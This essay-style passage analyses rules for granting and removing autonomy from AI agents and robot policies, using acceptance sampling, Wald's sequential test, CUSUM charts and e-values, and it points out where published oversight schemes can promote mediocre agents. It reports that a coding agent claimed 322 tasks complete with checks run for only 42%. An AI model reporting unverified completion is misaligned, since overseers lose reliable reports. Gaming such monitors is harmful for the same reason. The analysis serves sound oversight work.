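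The trigger for tightened inspection involves a similar choice. *On the relation between the distributions of stopping time and stopped sum* (2010) analyses a rule that waits for a set number of failed lots in a row, and derives how many defectives inspectors find before the switch. If the rule required two failed lots in a row, a supplier at 8% that started on normal inspection would deliver about 27 lots on average before the inspector tightened. If it required two rejections in any five lots, the supplier would deliver about 12. The quicker rule would also wrongly tighten inspection for the supplier at 4% after about 160 lots instead of 540, but that seems a reasonable trade when five accepted lots restore normal inspection.

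### Where the rules stop helping

The switching rules count a lot with three defectives in the sample and a lot with 15 as one rejection each. The Department of Defense accounts for severity by sorting defects into classes. A critical defect is likely to endanger people or disable a major piece of equipment such as a ship or a missile. A major defect is likely to make the item fail or become much less usable, and a minor one hardly matters. Buyers can set a separate acceptable level of defects for each class, and inspectors apply the switching rules to each class independently, so a supplier can be on reduced inspection for scratches and tightened inspection for faulty welds. Utah's medication groups now advance separately in much the same way.

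Sorting defects into classes by severity doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. The military plans go no lower than an acceptable defect level of 0.01%, and the Department of Defense warns against using them where buyers want defect rates in the parts-per-million range. By the rule of three, showing that a critical defect occurs in fewer than 0.01% of items would take about 30,000 items without one, or 1,500 lots for a buyer who samples 20 items from each. The switching rules also count a first critical defect like any other defect in its class.

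The rules also count results regardless of their cause. A supplier whose output stays 8% defective has about a 17% chance of passing five lots in a row under tightened inspection before its fifth rejection, and it would then return to normal inspection with nothing repaired. The military's later standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, requires the supplier to correct the cause as well as pass the five lots. That seems the better rule when the cause can be identified, because five successes alone are weak evidence of a repair.

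An inspector who follows the rules may still not know how good the supplier is. The inspection level sets how the next lot is inspected, but it summarizes the evidence only crudely. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* argues that providing information about actual quality and the risks of sampling is a core task of acceptance sampling, and proposes adding a formal assessment of lots and processes to ISO's procedures.

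The calculations above assume a supplier whose quality stays constant. If quality suddenly falls during reduced inspection, the inspector is checking the fewest items when more are needed. At a 12% defect rate, a sample of eight contains about one defective item on average, compared with 2.4 in a sample of 20. The requirement of steady production reduces this risk, because an interruption returns the supplier to normal inspection without waiting for a bad lot. ISO also limits each series to one producer using one production process, and applies the rules separately to any other. On that principle, an AI agent with a new model would return to normal inspection and its count of accepted lots would restart at zero.

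## Published rules for raising and lowering the autonomy of software agents

Factory inspectors know in advance how many good lots they must see before relaxing their checks and how many bad ones before restoring them. Software agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as databases or payment systems, and their designers have begun to publish similar rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the person's role, from operating the agent to merely observing it. Later schemes also specify what an agent must do to move between levels.

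*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and places it in one of four tiers. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tracks how often a person has to correct an agent's outputs. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) scores five traits, such as whether the agent finishes its tasks and asks for help at the right moments. Sato's document is an individual's draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and is not a standard. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) ranks agents from "Intern" to "Principal". *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) lists the evidence that a coding agent should produce before it works with less review.

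| Scheme | To rise a level | To lose a level |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Score 5 points above the new tier's floor, held for a whole window of 50 actions | Score at the tier's floor, safety below its own minimum, or a detected attempt to hijack the agent |
| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate below a ceiling and lower than three windows earlier; a quality check if one exists; human authorization | Correction rate above a limit, or tasks too unlike earlier ones |
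| Sato | All five scores at their thresholds, at least 20 sessions, no declining trend, no strongly negative event in 30 days, human approval | Any score below its threshold, one strongly negative event, or long inactivity |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 2, 4 and then 8 weeks at successive levels; accuracy above 95% and then 99%; no critical incidents; security tests and sign-offs | Any significant incident, for agents at the top level |
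| Khan and K S | Evidence set for each level, such as proof behind 95% of the agent's claims to have finished a task | Any measure past its limit |

### Many conditions to rise, one to fall

Most of these schemes promote an agent only if it meets every condition but demote it for a single breach, so demotion is easier than promotion even where the thresholds are identical. Suppose a fit agent has a 95% chance of keeping each of Sato's five scores above its threshold in a given month, and the scores vary independently. All five will be above their thresholds in only 77% of months. In the other 23%, the agent would miss a promotion and, if the same thresholds applied to demotion, would also face demotion.

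Weber and Taneja, Sato, and the Cloud Security Alliance all require human approval for a promotion, but Weber and Taneja lower a skill's level automatically. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, calls this difference "asymmetry by design". Any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, and the agent also loses a level when the team no longer has enough people to check its work.

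Sato departs from the pattern. The draft's introduction lets operators automate reductions in an agent's authority after strongly negative events, but its detailed rules allow this only for the mildest class of recommendation. Under those rules, an agent that commits a serious policy violation keeps its authority until a person approves the reduction. Strongly negative events also include an urgent request for help that nobody answered in time, so an agent can lose standing because a person was absent, and the reduction may have to wait for that person's approval.

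A designer can also build the asymmetry into the score. In *AgentCap* (2026), a system for restricting agents while they run, trust starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each anomaly removes 30% of the current score, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. One anomaly takes the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. If q is the share of outcomes that are anomalous, the score settles around an average of

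0.01·(1−q) / (0.01·(1−q) + 0.3·q).

The value is 0.77 when 1% of outcomes are anomalous and 0.39 when 5% are, and at 0.39 the agent loses its permission to write data. By choosing the two speeds, the designer in effect sets a limit on the anomaly rate somewhere between 1% and 5%, without having to state or defend it.

### Which rules anyone has tested

Few of these rules have been tested. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when the system had a professional's methods to follow. The pilot measured output quality and did not raise or lower any skill's level, so the promotion rule remains untested.

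Khan and K S studied 45 real coding sessions, all from one developer, but have not built the part of their system that would enforce the autonomy levels. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent reached the second of its four levels. People approved more than 95% of the agent's recommendations unchanged, but the Alliance doesn't say how many recommendations there were. AWS reports no test of its tiers.

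Two groups tested rules in artificial environments. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a rule with different thresholds for raising and lowering an agent across six levels of authority. The baseline thresholds are design choices not based on data, and the levels carry no actual permissions. In the AgentCap experiments, which covered 23 settings, the system isolated an agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, and a legitimate request still went through in every trial. These experiments show how the rules behave under different settings, but not whether high-scoring agents are reliable.

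The best evidence from real use is in Malik (2026), *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. Agents gain authority after sustained good performance on five measures and lose it automatically in any category of incident where failures become too frequent. Malik reports that they resolve over 90% of well-understood failures, take unnecessary action in under 5% of cases and have caused no critical incident. These results may owe more to the system's other safeguards, such as automatic rollback and limits on how many devices one action can affect, than to its rules for changing authority. The paper also omits the thresholds, the number of incidents and the number of promotions and demotions. Until somebody publishes such figures, the main way to judge these rules is to calculate what they would do.

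### Gates that a mediocre agent can pass

*Earned Autonomy*, a project blog, describes an agent that can earn permission to issue refunds. It moves up one tier with a 90% pass rate over at least 8 trials, and to full autonomy with 95% over at least 12, if a person approves. Since 11 out of 12 is 92%, an agent with 12 trials needs a perfect record. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 28% chance of passing all 12, and if the operator checks again after every new result, its chance of qualifying within 20 trials is 44%. Twelve clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 22%. The person who approves the promotion might catch the mistake, but they have the same 12 trials as evidence.

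The Cloud Security Alliance's top level requires more than 99% accuracy over at least eight weeks but sets no minimum number of actions. An agent with a true accuracy of 98% would have a 45% chance of passing if it took 40 actions in that time, and a 0.5% chance if it took 1,000. An agent that made no errors would need about 37 actions a week to show 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. *HAIF* has the same weakness, because it requires three, five and then eight work cycles but does not set the number of tasks in a cycle. However, it advises teams with enough data to set their sampling rates using methods from industrial quality control.

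Sato sets a minimum of only 20 sessions, and a single event can change some of the scores sharply. To calculate the precision score, the share of decisions that the agent later reversed is divided by a default of 5%, and the result is subtracted from 1. One reversal in 47 decisions gives 0.57, and two give 0.15. (The draft's example gives 0.90 for one reversal in 47, which doesn't follow from the default formula.) With so few decisions, a threshold on this score would mostly separate agents with no reversals from agents with one.

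### Hysteresis and the choice of window

Like the factory rules for tightened inspection, AWS's tiers have hysteresis, meaning that an agent needs a higher score to enter a tier than to stay in it. The top tier begins at a score of 91, but an agent must reach 96 to enter it and then stays until its score falls to 91.

Whether a five-point gap is enough depends on how much the score moves by chance. AWS combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency into one weighted score, so the score's random variation is hard to predict. If the score were the pass rate over 50 actions, its standard error near 90% would be √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or 4.2 points. The difference between two readings from separate windows would have a standard error of 6 points, which is larger than the gap.

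AWS also requires the agent to hold the higher score for an entire window, which most naturally means 50 readings in a row. If the score is the pass rate over 50 actions, each failure lowers it by two percentage points, so an agent can rise only if it has at most two failures, and five are enough to demote it. The table shows how agents with a constant true pass rate would fare.

| True pass rate | Chance that one reading is 96 or more | Chance that 50 readings in a row are | Chance that one reading is 90 or less |
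|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 79% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 54% | 22% | 10% |
| 93% | 31% | 6% | 27% |
| 90% | 11% | under 1% | 57% |

The gap between the thresholds would give little protection alone, since an agent at 93% could easily score 96% one week and 90% another. Having to hold the score makes promotion hard for such an agent.

Demotion has no such buffer. An agent with a true rate of 95%, well above the floor, scores 90% or less over 50 actions about a tenth of the time. If AWS checked only once every 50 actions, this agent would lose its tier after about 480 actions on average, and checking after every action makes the needless demotion come sooner. A window of 200 actions would help by reducing the standard error near 90% to 2.1 points, but the score would then take longer to reflect a real decline.

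That delay seems acceptable for ordinary failures, because AWS handles dangerous ones separately by setting a minimum safety score. Without that minimum, an agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks elsewhere would score 80, well inside the tier that AWS calls "Trusted", because safety makes up only 20% of the total. AWS doesn't say what the minimum is. If people reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70, but with perfect marks elsewhere it could still score 94 and enter the Trusted tier unless the minimum is above 70.

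AWS's readings come from a rolling window, which drops the oldest action each time it adds a new one. Successive readings share 49 of their 50 actions, so 50 readings in a row cover only 99 actions and are much weaker evidence than 50 separate tests. Weber and Taneja use non-overlapping windows for promotion and allow rolling ones for monitoring. This is sensible because separate windows prevent the same good run from counting repeatedly toward a promotion, while rolling windows catch a burst of failures wherever it falls. With separate windows, a burst of five failures could go unnoticed if two came at the end of one window and three at the start of the next.

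### The rule that corrections must fall

Weber and Taneja's promotion rule would never promote an agent that never needed correction, because it requires the current correction rate to be strictly lower than the rate three windows earlier. Such an agent's rate is zero in both windows, so it fails the condition.

The condition also holds back agents that are merely very good. Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the ceiling on corrections, so suppose each window has 20 outputs and the ceiling is 5%, or one correction. The table gives the chance that an agent whose quality isn't changing meets the conditions in one window.

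| True correction rate | Meets the ceiling | Meets the ceiling and shows a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 15% |
| 5% | 74% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% | 27% |

An agent that needs correction 10% of the time is almost twice as likely to qualify as one that needs it 1% of the time. The rule also makes it easier to return after a demotion. Three windows after the bad window that caused the demotion, the rule compares the agent's current results with that window, so almost any ordinary result will look like an improvement.

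Weber and Taneja want to detect genuine learning, but an operator deciding whether to stop reviewing an agent needs to know how good it is now. Dropping the condition would be the simplest fix. Accepting a tie would also let flawless agents pass and would raise the 1% agent's chance of passing from 15% to 85%.

### A separate record for each skill

Weber and Taneja keep a record for each skill because competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside companies, does the same. In its example, a sales agent assesses potential customers without review but may only draft contract negotiations. Some actions, such as legal commitments, require approval regardless of the agent's record.

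Keeping a separate record for each skill prevents a pooled total from obscuring rare, risky tasks, as it could in Utah, but leaves less evidence for each skill. If an agent spreads 50 actions evenly over five skills, each skill has only 10. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, compared with 6% for 50 trials. Reaching 59 failure-free trials in every skill would take at least 295 actions, and far more if one skill is rarely used. *The Agentic Company OS* does not specify how results should raise or lower an agent's autonomy in a skill.

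Demotion can use different divisions from promotion. Malik demotes an agent in one category when failures there pass a limit, and returns the whole system to giving advice if failures rise across all categories. A fault in a shared component might cause only one or two failures in each category, too few to pass any category's limit but enough to show clearly in the total.

### When the agent changes

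Designers disagree about how much of an agent's record should still count after it gets a new model or new instructions. The strictest rule is in Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which ties an agent's certificate to exact versions of its code, its model and the formal description of its industry's rules. Any change to these voids the certificate. Their pilot did not validate this requirement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly bars any promotion that depends on expired or inapplicable evidence.

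A full reset after each model change is safe but may make long probation pointless. The Cloud Security Alliance's minimum periods add up to 14 weeks, so if an operator changed the model every three months and started again each time, its agents would never reach the top level. Operators would then have a reason to avoid updates, including ones that fix faults.

AWS tests each change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools before release, and one unauthorized tool use in an adversarial test blocks the new version. If safety later falls below the minimum, AWS demotes the agent and restores the last stable version, so the record used to judge the agent is again that of the version running. Khan and K S propose replaying the same tasks on the old and new versions and demoting the agent if its results worsen.

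Replaying old tasks on a new version of an agent can justify keeping part of the old version's record. If the new version passes all of 100 independent tasks that the old one passed, its rate of new failures on such tasks is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. A record that supported a 95% success rate might then support about 92%, provided the replayed tasks resemble current work. That could be enough to keep the agent in a middle tier while it rebuilds the evidence for a higher one.

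Sato also moves each score halfway back toward a neutral 0.5 after 30 to 60 days without new evidence, so an effectiveness score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 after an idle month. The draft's rules for low scores contradict each other. One forbids any score to rise without new evidence, but another lets scores below 0.5 drift up to 0.5. Under the second rule, an agent with a low score could raise it by doing nothing.

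### Whether anyone is still checking

All of these calculations assume that someone has marked each trial correctly. Khan and K S found reason to doubt this when agents mark their own work. In the sessions they studied, the agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, but a check was run between the edit and the claim for only 136 of them (42%). The other 186 may have been fine, but counting them as successes would mean relying on the agent's claim alone. The 42% may also include failed checks, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed.

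Weber and Taneja acknowledge a related weakness in human review, which is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will correct 9% of outputs. If they grow used to approving and catch only 30%, the correction rate falls to 3%. The agent has not improved, but it now meets a 5% ceiling, and its correction rate has fallen, as the promotion rule requires.

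The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue as a main risk at its second level, where people approve every action, yet it also uses the approval rate at that level as evidence for promotion to the next. Under Sato's draft, an agent loses marks for asking about something trivial if a person approves its request for help in under 30 seconds, even though the reviewer may not have read the request.

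Weber and Taneja recommend that operators periodically seed the review queue with outputs containing known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The agent's true error rate is roughly the correction rate divided by the share of seeded errors caught. If reviewers correct 3% of real outputs but catch only 6 of 20 seeded errors, the agent is probably wrong about 10% of the time. If they catch 18 of 20, the estimate is 3.3%. AWS also plants test cases with known answers, but to check the agent rather than its reviewers.

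Seeded checks are short records too. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 72% and 98%. In this example, that range puts the agent's error rate between 3.1% and 4.2%, before allowing for chance in the correction rate. The seeded errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or reviewers will look more careful than they are. The operator has to remove every seeded error before it does harm, which is easy while people approve each output but harder once the agent acts first and people audit afterwards.

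## Robot policies judged trial by trial

Many of the rules for software agents allow a promotion only after a full window of trials, such as 50 actions. A robotics laboratory may only ever fill one such window, because somebody has to put the towel or carrot back after each attempt and the large models that control many robots run slowly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements, usually gets 10 to 60 trials in each setting. To save time, researchers want to stop as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow them to.

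### Why checking after every trial inflates false promotions

For a 5% requirement, the exact 95% bound allows promotion after 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. If the operator picks one of these tests in advance, a system whose true failure rate is exactly 5% has just under a 5% chance of passing.

If the operator checks after every trial and promotes the system the first time it meets any of the four conditions, its chance of promotion grows to 7.5% by trial 93, 9.3% by trial 124 and 10.6% by trial 153. With no limit on the number of trials, the system would eventually be promoted.

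Medical researchers faced the same problem when they analysed trials before all the patients had finished. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson, a British statistician, explained it to doctors. If researchers test the data ten times as it accumulates, using a 5% threshold each time, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to nearly 20%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they have to use a threshold of 1.07% for each test.

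Snyder and colleagues found the same fault in robotics when they ran Barnard's test after every trial. The test is a standard way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials, and running it repeatedly pushed its false positive rate above the 5% limit. Researchers make a less obvious version of this mistake when they add another 20 trials after an inconclusive batch of 50.

### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

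A sequential test is designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. Snyder and colleagues built one, called STEP, to decide whether a new policy succeeds more often than a baseline. They tried it on policies trained by imitation learning, in which a robot learns from human demonstrations.

The researcher first chooses the maximum number of trials for each policy, say 50, and the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better, say 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly, so the limit on the total risk so far rises by 0.1 percentage points with each trial. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough to stop at after one trial each, two trials each, and so on. It includes as many stopping points as the limit allows. It calculates the risk by assuming that the two policies are equally good, since a false winner is most likely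 then, and repeats the calculation for a range of success rates. The comparison can end with either policy ahead, or with no decision if the trials run out.

The table gives the main results. The first four rows come from real robots, with a 5% error limit, and the last three from simulation, with a 1% limit.

| Task | Success rates over all trials | Trials available per policy | STEP stopped after |
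|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two mixes of distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

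The paper's figure of up to 32% fewer trials compares STEP with other sequential tests. On cube stacking, for example, STEP needed 225 trials, while the better of two older methods needed 329. The saving over a fixed batch is often much larger. On the towel task, 31 of the 50 trials for each policy were unnecessary.

The spill comparison is the closest to a demotion decision because it tested a single policy, first with the kind of mug and towel it had trained on and then with unfamiliar ones. Eight trials in each condition were enough to show that the policy performed worse with the unfamiliar objects. For the carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues calculate that confirming gaps of eight or nine percentage points would require planning for about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times what robotics laboratories usually run.

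*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the method to scores other than plain success and failure. *AnyRank* (2026) extends it to ranking several policies at once. It gives more trials to the policies that are hardest to separate, and needs up to half as many hardware trials as other rigorous methods. All of these methods still depend on choosing the right unit to count as a trial. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, a robot does several jobs in a row without anyone resetting the scene, so a part it drops in one job may be in the way during the next. The paper therefore recommends counting whole runs as trials or adjusting for the dependence among jobs.

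A policy can also win such a comparison without being reliable enough to work alone. The better towel-folding policy succeeded in 46 of 50 trials, which shows with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is at least about 83%. If the researchers had stopped at trial 19, they would have known which policy was better, but they would have been even less certain of its success rate.

### Wald's test

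To decide on a promotion, an operator must compare a system with a requirement rather than with another system. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The operator names two failure rates, one unacceptable and one good, such as 5% and 1%. Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, uses the same pair in an example of sequential sampling.

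After each trial, the operator updates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is if the system fails 1% of the time than if it fails 5% of the time. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

- success: ln(0.99/0.95) = +0.041
- failure: ln(0.01/0.05) = −1.61

One failure therefore cancels 39 successes. The operator promotes the system when the ratio reaches an upper limit A, demotes it when the ratio falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise runs another trial.

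The limits follow from the error rates that the operator will accept. Let α be the chance of promoting a system that fails 5% of the time, and β the chance of demoting one that fails 1% of the time. Every record that ends in promotion is at least A times as probable for the good system as for the bad one. Adding up all such records, the good system's total chance of promotion must be at least A times the bad system's, so 1 − β ≥ A·α. By the same reasoning, every record that ends in demotion is at most B times as probable for the good system, so β ≤ B·(1 − α). Wald set the limits where these become equalities:

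A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

If the operator accepts a 1% chance of false promotion and a 10% chance of needless demotion, A is 90 and B is about 0.101. Their logarithms, 4.50 and −2.29, are the limits for promotion and demotion. A system reaches the upper limit after 110 straight successes. Two failures bring the sum to −3.22, so the system is demoted if the second failure comes within the first 24 trials. A system that fails once before promotion needs 149 successes.

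The next table gives the exact results of this rule. For comparison, the last column shows a fixed test with similar error rates, which takes 229 trials and allows up to four failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of promotion, Wald | Average trials, Wald | Chance of promotion, 229 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 166 | 92% |
| 2% | 62% | 208 | 52% |
| 3% | 20% | 162 | 18% |
| 5% | 1% | 68 | 1% |

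The sequential test saves the most time on bad systems, which it rejects after 68 trials on average. It also demotes only 6% of good systems, fewer than the 10% the operator accepted, because the last failure usually pushes the sum well below the lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved, as Snyder and colleagues note, that when the choice is between two exact failure rates, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average. An individual test can still run past 229 trials, which is a problem for a laboratory that has booked a robot for a week.

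A system that fails 3% of the time meets a requirement of at most 5% failures, but this rule demotes it 80% of the time. The 10% limit on needless demotion applies only to systems that fail 1% of the time or less. An operator content with a 3% system would need to set a higher good rate, which makes the test longer.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

Under these settings, 110 straight successes promote a system and two early failures demote it. Part of this difference comes from the operator treating a false promotion as ten times less acceptable than a needless demotion. If both error rates are 5% instead, the limits are plus and minus 2.94. Promotion then takes 72 straight successes, and two early failures still demote the system.

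A harder task isolates the effect of the error rates. Suppose a robot is learning to stack cubes, and the laboratory considers a failure rate of 60% unacceptable and 40% good. A success now adds 0.405 and a failure subtracts the same amount. With both error rates at 5%, eight straight successes promote the policy and eight straight failures demote it. With the stricter limit on false promotion, promotion takes 12 straight successes and demotion takes 6 straight failures.

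So the chosen error rates make promotion about twice as demanding as demotion in this example, while the rarity of failures makes it 36 times as demanding in the earlier one. Most of the asymmetry comes from failures being stronger evidence than successes. A good system and a bad one both succeed nearly all the time, so another success hardly helps to tell them apart. A failure helps much more because the bad system fails five times as often.

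The number of successes that one failure cancels also depends on the failure rate the operator assumes for a good system. If that rate is 2% instead of 1%, one failure cancels 29 successes. If it is 0.1%, one failure cancels 78, and a single failure in the first 33 trials is enough for demotion at the original error rates. The test counts a dropped cube and an injured bystander as one failure each, so these weights apply only to ordinary failures.

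A robotics laboratory limited to 60 trials could demote a policy under these rules but could never promote one. To promote one, it would have to tolerate more failures, accept a greater risk of false promotion, or run more trials.

### Watching a system after promotion

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a promoted system keeps working and may get worse. A customer might change a warehouse's layout, or a gripper might wear out. If the operator kept the same running sum after promotion, the system's good history would hide the change. After 500 successes the sum has risen by 20.6, and it would take 13 failures in a row to cancel that rise.

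E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It reverses the signs, so that failures push the sum up and successes pull it down, and it never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + 1.61) after a failure, or max(0, old sum − 0.041) after a success.

The chart signals an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a system with 500 straight successes has no more credit than one with 50.

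Suppose the alarm limit is 4 and a robot's chart stands at zero. The robot fails once, which raises the sum to 1.61. Ten successes lower it to 1.20, a second failure raises it to 2.81, and eight more successes lower it to 2.48. A third failure raises it to 4.09 and triggers the alarm. The robot has failed three times in 21 trials, and its record before the first of those failures does not affect the result.

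Setting the limit involves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay. A false alarm demotes a system that is still good, and delay is the number of trials a worsened system completes before the alarm. The figures in the table are for a system that fails 1% of trials when good and 5% after it worsens, with the chart at zero when the change happens.

| Limit h | Average trials before a false alarm | Average trials before a real change is caught |
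|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,130 | 63 |
| 4 | 3,450 | 87 |
| 5 | 10,400 | 113 |

Raising the limit by one cuts false alarms to about a third and adds about 25 trials to the delay. A worsened system fails once in 20 trials, so the longer delay means roughly one extra failure. The higher limit seems worthwhile if an ordinary failure does little harm and a demotion is a nuisance, but even one extra failure may be too many if it could injure someone.

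Only checked trials count toward the delay. If an operator reviews every task before promotion and one in ten afterwards, an alarm with a limit of 4 goes off after about 870 tasks and 43 failures. Automatic checks can shorten the delay if they catch the same failures a person would.

Any limit, like the factory rules, will eventually demote a good system, so the operator needs an easy way to check an alarm and restore the system's status if the alarm was false.

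### Two charts for trainees

Hospitals have a similar problem with doctors who are learning a procedure, and medical researchers have paired Page's chart, the ordinary CUSUM, with a second one. The ordinary chart assumes that performance is adequate and accumulates evidence that it isn't. The second, the learning-curve CUSUM, assumes that the trainee is not yet competent. Successes move the score towards a limit at which the supervisor declares competence, and failures move it back, but never past zero. In *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery*, researchers used the learning-curve chart on one spine surgeon until the surgeon qualified, and then switched to the ordinary chart.

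Eisenberg, Alcazar and colleagues (2017), in *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, report on a sonographer who had done more than 10,000 general gynaecological scans but was new to mapping endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. They compared her scans of 94 women who later had surgery with the surgeons' findings. They set the acceptable failure rate at 10% and the unacceptable rate at 25%. Using simulations, they chose a limit that would give an inadequate trainee a 10% chance of qualifying within 100 procedures.

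She qualified in identifying ovarian cysts caused by the disease after 20 scans, with no errors. She needed 26 scans to qualify for bladder nodules because she missed one in her fifth case. That error added only six scans because her score was still low and could not fall below zero.

For the ligaments that support the womb, she qualified after 44 scans. But over the whole series she was wrong about them in 35% of cases, well above the rate the researchers considered unacceptable. Qualifying took at least 20 successes, so at most 24 of her 33 errors could have come in the first 44 scans, and at least nine must have come in the last 50. She therefore failed on at least 18% of the scans she did after qualifying, when the acceptable rate was 10%. A supervisor who relied on the first chart alone would have missed this, which is a good reason to start the second chart as soon as a trainee qualifies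 on the first.

The resetting score suits trainees because their early results are a poor guide to their current skill. In *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy*, a trainee learning to examine bladders with a flexible camera performed 383 procedures, failing in 38% of the first 128, 13% of the next group and 6% of the last group. Pooling all the procedures would give a failure rate of about 19%, three times the rate in the last group. A robot policy in training, or an agent whose developers keep fixing its faults, could improve in much the same way.

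However, the reset also lets unreliable systems qualify eventually. If an operator replaces Wald's test with a learning-curve chart and keeps the upper limit of 4.50, a system that fails 1% of the time qualifies after 162 trials on average, and the chart never rejects it. A system that fails 5% of the time also qualifies, after about 3,700 trials on average, whereas Wald's test would reject it 99% of the time. An operator who uses the chart should therefore cap the number of trials, as Eisenberg and colleagues did when they calculated the risk over 100 procedures.

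The charts also depend on a sensible definition of success. *Learning curve for full-endoscopic lumbar decompression via interlaminar approach* counted a back operation as a failure if it took more than 80 minutes. Operating time is easy to measure, but a surgeon could meet that standard by working quickly and badly, and so could a robot scored on how fast it clears a table.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the operator stops

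Operators often can't say in advance how long a test will last, because a robot may break down or a manager may want an answer early. STEP requires a maximum number of trials, and Wald's guarantee assumes that the operator continues until the sum reaches a limit. Anytime-valid tests control the risk of a false positive however often the operator checks the results and whenever they stop.

Most of these tests use e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, and an e-process is a running version of it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains the idea as betting. Imagine starting with one dollar and betting against the claim that a system fails at least 5% of the time. Wald's likelihood ratio provides a suitable bet: each success multiplies the money by 1.042 and each failure by 0.2.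 If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bettor gains nothing on average. If the failure rate is higher, the bettor loses money on average.

If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor's one dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. An operator who wants no more than a 1% chance of false promotion therefore waits until the bettor has 100 dollars, which takes 112 straight successes. That is only two more than Wald's test requires, and the operator may pause, resume or extend the test at will.

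Anytime-valid methods are at a disadvantage mainly when two policies perform similarly. Snyder and colleagues tested one against STEP and found it much less likely to detect a ten-point gap between policies within 500 trials. On the simulated eggplant task, it needed 192 trials to STEP's 131. It did just as well when the gap was large, and on the spill task it stopped after seven trials, one sooner than STEP. A laboratory with a firm limit on trials and two similar policies should probably use STEP, while an operator who plans to keep collecting results indefinitely would benefit more from the anytime guarantee.

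Such a test is less suited to catching a decline after promotion. Suppose the operator starts a new one-dollar bet at promotion, against the claim that the system still fails only 1% of the time. Each success now shrinks the money, and after 500 in a row only about a billionth of a dollar is left. The operator would then need a long series of failures to recover. Page's chart avoids this problem by resetting at zero, but it gives up the lasting guarantee against false alarms.

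Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent while it works on a task. A second model scores each step. E-valuator calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run when that ratio passes a limit. In tests on six datasets with three agents, it caught more failing runs than other methods and controlled false alarms better. On one dataset, stopping likely failures early preserved up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, the units of text that determine the cost.

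The limit could be 1/α if the true probabilities of the scores were known, but nobody knows them, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from earlier runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of those earlier runs. E-valuator also needs at least 59 successful runs to set its limit for a 5% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, for the same reason that 59 clean trials support a 95% success rate. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.

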